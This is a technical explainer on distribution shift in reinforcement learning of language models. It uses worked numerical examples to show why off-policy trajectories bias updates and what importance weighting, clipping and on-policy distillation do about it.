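# Distribution shift in reinforcement learning of language models, and why training on off-distribution trajectories degrades results

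## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a late stage in the training of large language models. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, which is also the newest, a program can check whether an answer is correct.

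A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and a distribution shift is a difference between two such distributions. RL deliberately shifts the model's distribution by changing which texts it is likely to write. Its update rule assumes that the answers came from the model being trained, but in practice they often come from an older copy of the model, a different program running the same weights, a stronger model, or a person.

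### From next-token prediction to trajectories

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prefix is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. For any prefix the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The quick brown fox", to take the example of Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a well-trained model gives "jumps" a high probability. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

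$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Multiplying many token probabilities gives a tiny number. If every token of a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, so training code adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in RL terms. The model is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The prefix is the state, and the next token is the action. A complete output, including any reasoning and tool calls, is a *trajectory* or rollout. For plain text, the only randomness is in sampling the token, which is then added to the end of the prefix to form the next state.

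### One training step

The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that the policy would write. Nobody can enumerate all possible answers, so the gradient has to come from samples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the method under the name REINFORCE. For a language model with weights $\theta$ and reward $R$ it reads:

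$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make token $y_t$ more likely. The reward minus a baseline $b$ determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Williams proved that updates of this form follow the gradient of expected reward on average. He also gave a version for tasks in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, which are scored on the finished answer.

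If the policy gave the drawn token probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that token's score before the softmax is $1-p$. The gradient with respect to any other token's score is minus that other token's probability. A positive weight therefore raises the drawn token's score and lowers the rest, and a negative weight does the reverse. Before weighting, the gradient on the drawn token's score is larger for rarer tokens. It is 0.99 for a token drawn at probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one drawn at 0.9.

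Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not change the average update, provided that $b$ does not depend on the drawn token. Suppose the policy gives token A probability 0.8 and token B probability 0.2. In the 80% of draws that produce A, A's score changes by +0.2, and in the 20% that produce B, it changes by −0.8. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. Shen and colleagues prove the general case by noting that the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero. The cancellation requires tokens to be drawn with the same probabilities that appear in the gradient.

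The baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing, and training pushes up the probability of right answers even on a question that the model never fails. A trajectory's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline.

### A group of four answers

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each prefix. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, which is costly. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares answers to the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

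$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and every token of the answer receives it.

If four answers to a mathematics question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token is weighted by the advantage of its answer, so any harmless false step in the first and fourth answers gets +1, while the sound steps before the mistake in the second and third get −1. The exact size of the advantages depends on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.87 here.

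If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would each have had −0.58. A correct answer thus gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Real runs use larger groups; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

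### The clipped objective

REINFORCE in its pure form uses each batch of answers for one update and then throws it away. Since writing answers is slow, PPO takes several updates from the same batch. After the first of them the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and the objective accounts for this with a ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

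The numerator is the token's probability under the current weights, the denominator its probability when the answer was written. This is an *importance ratio*, a correction for samples from another distribution. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited its influence by clipping, and GRPO took over the same device:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\text{mean}_{x}\;\text{mean}_{i}\;\text{mean}_{t}\;\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}_\epsilon(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)$$

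The formula averages first over the tokens $t$ of each answer, then over the answers $i$ in a group, then over the prompts $x$. The function $\text{clip}_\epsilon$ leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer limit.

The original version also subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference copy of the model. Some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits this penalty. PPO's objective has the same clipped term, with the critic's estimate for each token in place of $A_i$.

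Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had probability 0.30 when the model generated it. If the answer has advantage +1, the token is pushed up until its probability reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. If the advantage is −1, it is pushed down until its probability reaches 0.24. The rule is one-sided because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. For example, if a token in a bad answer has become more likely and now has probability 0.45, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term, −1.5, is smaller than the clipped one, −1.2, so the update still pushes the token down.

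Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39, worse than the untrained policy, without a clip or penalty. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results support the idea of a limit on reused data but are weak evidence about the right $\epsilon$ for a language model.

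The clip also does not limit the first update on a fresh batch. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) observes that the ratio is 1 everywhere at that point, so nothing is clipped and one large step can move the policy far before the limit applies. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. Under that schedule the clip has no effect, as long as the recorded probabilities are exact. Even so, *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) counts PPO and GRPO among the most popular RL methods for language models.

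### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to predict the tokens of example outputs. Its loss is the sum of $-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$ over those tokens, which is the pre-training loss applied to a smaller and better collection of text. Patel derives REINFORCE from SFT by multiplying each example's loss by a reward. SFT is therefore equivalent to REINFORCE with a weight of 1 on every token, applied to outputs that the model did not generate.

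That change of author also changes the prefixes. In SFT, the model is trained to continue text that a person or another model began, but in use it must continue its own. The SFT examples also stay fixed while the model changes. *TMS* (2026) contrasts this with RL, where the answers come from the evolving policy itself.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest form is SFT on answers that the teacher wrote. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) develops *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each prefix the student reached. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares these methods to learning chess. RL is like playing without a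 coach and getting one result per game. Imitating the teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like playing and having each move graded.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the update uses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model, in advance | The next token of the example |
| Distillation on teacher answers | The teacher | The next token of the teacher's answer |
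| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each token |
| RL with GRPO | The model under training | One advantage for the whole answer |

### Measuring distance and spread

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ averages the logarithm of the ratio $P/Q$ over outcomes drawn from $P$, so the order matters. For example, a model might give two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5 each before training ($Q$) and 0.9 and 0.1 after training ($P$). With natural logarithms, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is then 0.37 and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.51. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001, the two values become 0.69 and 2.76. The first is now close to its maximum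 of 0.693, but the second grows without limit as the less likely token's probability approaches zero, because an average over $Q$ still gives that token half the weight.

In distillation, the *forward* KL is $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ and the *reverse* KL is $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$. According to *KDRL* (2025), SFT on the teacher's answers minimises the forward KL, and training on the student's own answers minimises the reverse KL. This correspondence holds when the KL is measured over whole answers. When it is measured at each token, either KL can be used with either source of answers. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' basic on-policy method applies the forward KL at each token of answers that the student wrote.

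*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(P)=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$. For the two tokens above, it is 0.69 when each has probability 0.5, 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.008 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so the answers in a group tend to get equal rewards, which give zero advantages.

### Three comparisons under one name

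"Off-distribution" can refer to three different comparisons, which can vary independently and which the sections below treat separately. For example, at the first update of a run, the model is still identical to its starting point, but a stronger teacher's answers may be ones it would almost never write. After hundreds of updates, a model trained only on its own fresh samples may differ greatly from its starting point.

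Researchers can measure how much RL has changed a model by comparing the current model with the starting model, which is the model as it was when RL began. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) made this comparison token by token for two RL-trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, on their answers to competition mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, was near zero for most tokens. A variant replaces the starting model with ordinary human language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines *language drift* as the expected $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which becomes large when a model gives very little probability to what people would write.

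Training is *on-policy* when the answers are sampled from the current model's distribution and *off-policy* when they come from any other distribution. Human examples and answers from a teacher model are off-policy, but Ritter and colleagues describe two less visible sources of off-policy data. Large runs use separate programs to generate answers and to update the weights, and the two programs may compute different probabilities from identical weights. The program that generates answers may also be using weights that are several updates old.

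A model may be tested on questions that differ from those used in training. *DeepSeekMath* ran RL only on questions related to two English-language collections, GSM8K and MATH, yet accuracy on the Chinese benchmark CMATH also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructed a case in which RL lowered accuracy on questions it did not train on. SFT first taught Gemma 3 27B a mixture of two behaviours, and RL then rewarded correct answers to questions with one label. Accuracy under that label rose from 46.4% to 91.8%, but accuracy on the same questions with the other label fell from 44.3% to zero, because RL had selected one of the two behaviours taught by SFT.

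## Why samples from another distribution distort the update

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged only if the policy being trained generates the tokens. When the tokens come from another distribution, even giving every answer the same reward moves the model towards that distribution.

### A constant reward that still moves the model

Suppose a prefix has two possible next tokens, A and B. The *trainer*, the copy of the model whose weights the update changes, gives each a probability of 0.5. The *sampler*, the copy that writes the answers, gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so the rewards don't indicate which token is better.

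When the sampler draws A, the gradient on A's logit (its score before the softmax) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When it draws B, the gradient on A's logit is −0.5. The average gradient is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises A's logit. If the trainer had drawn the tokens, the two contributions would have been 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, so the logit would not have changed on average.

More generally, let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities for token $v$ at some prefix. With a constant reward of 1, the expected policy gradient with respect to the logit of $v$ is $q_v-p_v$, which is zero for every token only when the two distributions are equal. Supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's tokens gives the same expected update, so an off-policy run with a constant reward amounts to distillation with the sampler as the teacher.

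### The drift term and the covariance term

Real rewards vary, and the update then mixes this distillation with learning from the rewards. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. Write $s$ for the gradient of the trainer's log-probability of the drawn token, and $\bar s$ for its average when the sampler draws. At any prefix,

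$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift term}}+\underbrace{\text{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{covariance term}}$$

This follows from the rule that the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The *drift term* depends on the rewards only through their average at that prefix, so it pulls the trainer towards the sampler regardless of which tokens earned the reward. The covariance term depends on which tokens go with which rewards, and the model learns the task from this term.

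Suppose that answers with A earn 1 and answers with B earn 0. The expected push on A's logit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, of which the drift term contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the covariance term 0.24. If B is the right token instead, the expected push is −0.20, with +0.04 from drift and −0.24 from covariance. On-policy updates would have been +0.25 and −0.25. The covariance term is close to these values in both cases, so most of the error comes from drift, which raises A's logit even when A is wrong. The covariance term is still off by 0.01 because it is an average over the sampler's tokens, and this gap grows as the two distributions move apart.

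Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the average reward in the drift term to the average reward minus $b$. A baseline therefore changes the direction of training off-policy, although it only reduces noise on-policy. With a constant reward of 1, a baseline of 1 removes the push on A, and a baseline of 2 turns it into −0.1, away from the sampler. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that, for whole answers, a positive baseline acts like a reward for increasing $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{sampler}\,\|\,\text{trainer})$, and a negative one like a penalty on it.

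### Why a sampler that follows the trainer is worse than a fixed one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works well on text from a completely different model, even though that mismatch is far larger than any rounding difference between two copies of the same weights. The drift term alone therefore cannot explain why RL runs collapse. Marek and Ryabinin attribute the difference to the teacher, which stays fixed in SFT.

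In the two-token case, a fixed sampler keeps choosing A with probability 0.6. The trainer's own probability of A moves toward 0.6, changing less as it gets closer, and stops there. The trainer ends up copying the sampler, which is harmless if the sampler was reasonably good.

In online RL, the software copies the trainer's new weights into the sampler at regular intervals. If the sampler's error always multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, the error compounds with each copy. Once the trainer gives A a probability of 0.60, the refreshed sampler gives it 0.69. When the trainer reaches 0.69, the next sampler gives 0.77, and after ten such rounds the trainer is at 0.98, even though A and B receive the same reward. Real runs refresh the sampler long before the trainer matches it, which makes each step smaller but doesn't change its direction. This drift requires a systematic error, since errors that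 changed sign at random from one refresh to the next would largely cancel.

Centring rewards on the group's mean, as GRPO does, reduces this drift. On-policy, centring a group of $G$ answers merely scales the expected gradient by $1-1/G$. Off-policy, it also makes the average advantage over all answers to a prompt zero, which removes the drift at the first token. Drift can remain at later tokens, because the average advantage depends on the prefix. Suppose half of all answers to a prompt are right. The average centred reward is then +0.4 after a promising prefix, from which 90% of continuations succeed, and −0.4 after a prefix that already contains a mistake, from which only 10% succeed. With the push of 0.1 from the worked case, the drift terms are +0.04 and −0.04, compared with +0.09 and +0.01 for uncentred rewards of 1 and 0.

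So the update still moves the trainer towards the sampler after good prefixes and away from it after bad ones, even where the next token has no influence on the result. A critic that exactly predicted the expected reward at every prefix would remove this drift, as Marek and Ryabinin note, but GRPO has no critic.

They tested the argument by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They perturbed the sampler's weights slightly to create a controlled mismatch. The sampler stayed fixed in the offline runs and followed the trainer in the online runs. They tested each setting under three reward schemes with three random seeds, for 18 runs in all. In the offline runs, training was stable only with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the online runs, that scheme was the least stable of the three, and group-centred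 rewards were the most stable.

The size of the mismatch does not easily explain the reversal, which is consistent with two separate causes: drift towards a moving sampler when rewards are positive, and some other failure when rewards are negative and the data are fixed. Further runs on a 0.6-billion-parameter model support the first cause. As noise in the sampler's weights increased over three levels, one widely spaced set of collapses came at about steps 160, 80 and 20, as expected if an error accumulates. At the highest noise level, only runs with score centering, which subtracts $\bar s$ and so cancels the drift term, were stable.

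Marek and Ryabinin use small models, short answers and deliberately severe mismatches as a stand-in for long runs with mild mismatches. Concluding that mild drift accumulates in the same way over many thousands of steps is still an extrapolation.

Other work finds that the mismatch grows during training. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. They trace the growth to the objective crediting the wrong tokens, which creates a spurious signal that training then follows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, observed gradient noise and mismatch rising together and treat the mismatch as partly a product of the optimisation. Both accounts are compatible with drift, but they imply that the constant error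 in the two-token example is too simple and that a mismatch measured at the start of a run may understate the later one.

### Negative rewards on text the model would not write

The instability of the offline runs has a different source. Consider rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a fixed sampler $q$ and no correction. Le Roux and colleagues show that the average update then maximises

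$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}} q(y)\log p(y)\;-\;\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} q(y)\log p(y)$$

The first sum has an upper bound because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, but the second does not. Cutting the probability of a wrong answer from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ improves the objective as much as cutting it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$. Training can therefore keep lowering these probabilities indefinitely, driving logits towards minus infinity and damaging whatever else depends on the same weights.

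On-policy sampling prevents this because the model rarely writes answers that have become improbable. Suppose token B is wrong and the trainer's probability for it has fallen to 0.01. If the trainer draws its own tokens, B comes up 1% of the time, and those draws push B's logit by an average of −0.01 × 0.99, or about −0.01. In a fixed data set where B makes up 40% of the draws, the average push is −0.4 × 0.99, or about −0.40, and it hardly changes as the trainer's probability for B falls further.

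Le Roux and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As training became more off-policy, uncorrected REINFORCE lost substantial accuracy. PPO stopped improving but did not lose accuracy, because its clipping blocked useful updates as well as harmful ones.

An update that lowers a bad token's probability also moves the probability it removes to other tokens. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that most of it goes to the token that was already the most likely, which they call the *squeezing effect*. This follows from the softmax gradient, because a negative update raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

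Let three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and apply one large negative update, with a step size of 1:

| Penalised token | First token, from 0.90 | Second token, from 0.09 | Third token, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third, which is unlikely | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| The first, which is likely | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Penalising the unlikely token also halves the probability of the second token, which was not the one penalised. Penalising the likely token spreads probability to both alternatives. On-policy samples usually produce this kind of update, but text from another author often contains unlikely tokens, and penalising those lowers the probability of other tokens too.

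Ren and Sutherland measured the consequences in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on pairs written in advance by people or other models. Over eight epochs, the log-probability of almost every answer they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. The exception was the string made of the model's own most likely token at each position, which rose from −113 to −63. Concentrating probability this way makes repeated phrases more likely.

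To test the squeezing explanation, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. This weakened the squeezing. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The eventual benefit of training on rejected answers is good evidence for the mechanism. However, Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect only for logistic regression, and in a full language model the positive and negative updates also influence each other through shared weights.

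### Importance weights remove the bias

Both problems have the same exact solution in principle. *Importance sampling* multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the distribution one wants to its probability under the distribution that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The identity holds because the average on the right weights each term by $q(y)$, which cancels the denominator. The sampler must give nonzero probability to every answer the trainer could produce. If $f$ is the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, the right-hand side is the on-policy gradient, computed from the sampler's answers.

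In the two-token case, A gets the weight 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The push on A's logit becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is correct for a constant reward. The weights also limit the negative updates. A wrong token with probability 0.01 under the trainer and 0.40 under the sampler gets a weight of 0.025, which shrinks its average push from −0.40 to −0.01.

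An answer, though, is a long string of tokens. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source library for RL training, writes the weight of a whole trajectory as the product of its token ratios:

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

If every token's ratio is 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 21,000, and that answer would dominate its batch. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004, and the answer would contribute almost nothing. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but their product still varies more widely as answers get longer.

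The *chi-squared divergence* measures this spread. It is the average squared ratio under the sampler, minus 1. For one token in the worked case, it is 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4 − 1, or 0.042. If each of $T$ tokens repeated that case independently, the average squared weight of the answer would be $1.042^T$, which is 59 for 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{17}$ for 1,000, while the average weight would stay at 1. Almost every answer would then have a weight near zero, and the correct average would depend on a few enormous weights that a real batch will almost never contain.

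The weights remain usable for longer when the mismatch is smaller. If the sampler gives A a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.6, the average squared weight is 1.5 after 1,000 tokens and 55 after 10,000.

### Weighting each token separately

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. If they aren't clipped, these ratios cancel the drift term exactly at every prefix, because the calculation with 0.83 and 1.25 applies to a single token. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains that they don't correct for which prefixes were sampled or how the answers were completed. The prefixes still come from the sampler, so the update gives too much influence to prefixes that the trainer would seldom reach and too little to others. The rewards also depend on how the sampler finished the answer, and the trainer might have finished it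 better or worse.

These errors are small when all ratios are close to 1 and the sequence is short, because the product of the ratios is then approximately 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. For ten tokens with a ratio of 1.01, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.10, but for 1,000 tokens the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11.

Li and Liu (2025), in the first of a series of posts on training collapse, summarise the choice by how each error grows with the length $T$:

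| Weight | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | $O(T^2\,\Delta_{\max})$ | Lower |
| One ratio for the whole answer | None | $O\big((1+\bar\chi^2_{\max})^T\big)$ |

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies at any token, and $\bar\chi^2_{\max}$ is a bound on the chi-squared divergence per token. Bias moves the average update in a wrong direction, and more data does not correct this. Variance makes individual updates unreliable without changing their average, so training needs much smaller steps or much larger batches. Li and Liu derive how each affects one step of gradient ascent, assuming a smooth objective, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the model's parameters. Both orders describe worst cases. The second paper in the series, also by Li and Liu (2025), uses the cancellation above to prove that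 the whole-answer weight is unbiased.

Li and Liu consider the token-level bias tolerable when it comes only from updates to the model's weights, which the algorithm can keep small. They consider it dangerous when differences in software or expert routing add to it, because clipping the size of the update does not limit those differences. Truncating or masking the importance weights is a compromise between the two rows of the table, but it introduces some bias.

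The square of the length deserves some caution because Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) have corrected several derivations in the post that began the series. But *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a full derivation of a bound that also contains the squared length. This bound limits how far the objective with token-level ratios can be from the true change in expected reward when rewards are between 0 and 1.

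Their derivation uses *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities (0.1 in the worked case). If it is at most $\epsilon$ at every token, the two policies' distributions over prefixes can differ by up to $(t-1)\epsilon$ by position $t$. The error at that position is at most this difference times another multiple of $\epsilon$. Summing over an answer gives

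$$|\text{error}|\;\le\;2T(T-1)\,\epsilon^2\;\le\;T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest value of $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{sampler}\,\|\,\text{trainer})$ at any token. For 4,096 tokens and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the bound is 1,677. No expected reward can change by more than 1, so a bound of that size guarantees nothing.

Li and colleagues also prove tighter bounds. One grows as $T^{3/2}$ and gives 35 for the same example. Another, which also requires the divergence over the whole answer to be small, grows in proportion to $T$ and gives 4.1. Even the best of these is above 1, so it does not guarantee that an update which improves the token-level objective improves the model. For the $T^{3/2}$ bound to give any guarantee at this length, $\delta$ would have to fall below about $3\times10^{-6}$. Because these are upper limits, a training run can make steady progress even when all of them are too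 large to guarantee improvement. The practical lesson is that a mismatch that is safe for answers of 100 tokens may not be safe for answers of 10,000.

### Prefixes that training never visited

Differences between prefixes also cause problems in training without rewards. If a student model has trained only on a teacher's prefixes, one unusual token of its own may create a prefix that the training data never covered, where further errors are more likely.

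In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyse this for a learner that imitates an expert over $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, because an error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and may spoil all the steps that follow. If the learner instead disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that it visits itself, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

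Mistakes can actually grow with the square of the sequence length, so the square is not just the result of a loose proof. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner receives the correct previous output during training but must use its own during testing. One error then makes later outputs wrong until a second error undoes it. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sequence of 1,000 steps, their formula gives about 47 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every input were correct.

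One remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and train the learner on all the examples collected so far. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

How much a language model gains from training on its own prefixes depends on how its answers are scored. If the whole answer receives a single grade between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most 1. The student departs from the teacher's text somewhere in the answer with probability at most $T\epsilon$, so its expected loss is at most $T\epsilon$ even if it has trained only on the teacher's prefixes. The quadratic penalty therefore applies only to tasks in which every step has its own loss.

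For single-grade tasks, the benefit of training on the student's own prefixes depends on $u$. If one wrong token ruins the answer beyond repair, $u$ is 1 and the two bounds are equal. If the teacher could correct the error within a few lines, $u$ is close to 0, and a student trained on its own prefixes can learn to make the same correction.

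## Choosing whose trajectories to train on

Training only on what the current model has just written avoids these errors, but it limits the model to answers it can already produce. Most training pipelines therefore include text from a stronger model or a person at some stage.

| Source | What it can teach | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, scored by a reward | Which of its existing methods work | Many samples per question | No signal when every answer fails |
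| A stronger model's answers | Methods and knowledge the model lacks | Generating and checking the answers | The model trains on prefixes it rarely reaches |
| A person's answers | Also what no available model can do | Expert time | As above, and there are no token probabilities from which to compute a correction |
| The model's own answers, graded by a stronger model | The teacher's next-token choices at the model's own prefixes | Access to the teacher's probabilities | Grades lose value once the answer contains a mistake |
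| A mixture | New methods, plus practice in using them | Tuning the proportions | Two styles of writing pull the model in different directions |

### What the model can learn from itself

According to Thinking Machines, a reward on the finished answer provides a fixed amount of information however long the answer is, whereas a grade on every token provides more as the answer gets longer. The reward provides no information on questions that the model never gets right.

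Training a model on its own answers without a reward can even make it worse. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. The expected update is zero at the start, yet scores on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any finite batch differs slightly from the distribution it was sampled from, so the first update changes the model a little, and the stored answers are off-policy from then on.

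### Imitating a teacher's text

SFT on a stronger model's answers can teach the student model what it doesn't already know. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so later prompts helped less than earlier ones.

The weakness of training on a teacher's trajectories is that the student learns to continue from the teacher's prefixes rather than its own. Suppose the teacher begins 90% of its solutions to a type of problem with a substitution that the student would choose 5% of the time. Nearly all the training tokens then come after that substitution, so the student gets almost no practice in continuing from its own usual opening or recovering from its own mistakes. This matters little if SFT also teaches the student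 to begin with the substitution, but otherwise the student still starts in its old way at inference and its errors compound.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tracked this process while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell during the first few epochs, rose above its original level, and then slipped as the model overfitted. DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 6,132 tokens, while Qwen's averaged 659 before training, so Qwen had to change how it wrote before the data helped. After one epoch, its answers averaged 9,966 tokens, longer than DeepSeek-R1's, and it scored 42.5% on AMC competition problems, down from 43.8% before training.

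### The student writes and the teacher grades

On-policy distillation removes this mismatch, because the student writes the answers. In the version that Thinking Machines used, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's:

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the update lowers the token's probability. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. The advantage averaged over the student's choices at a prefix equals minus the reverse KL, so it is zero when the two models agree. The teacher can score existing text in one pass, which takes much less time than generating it. Training can use unfinished answers because it needs no final reward.

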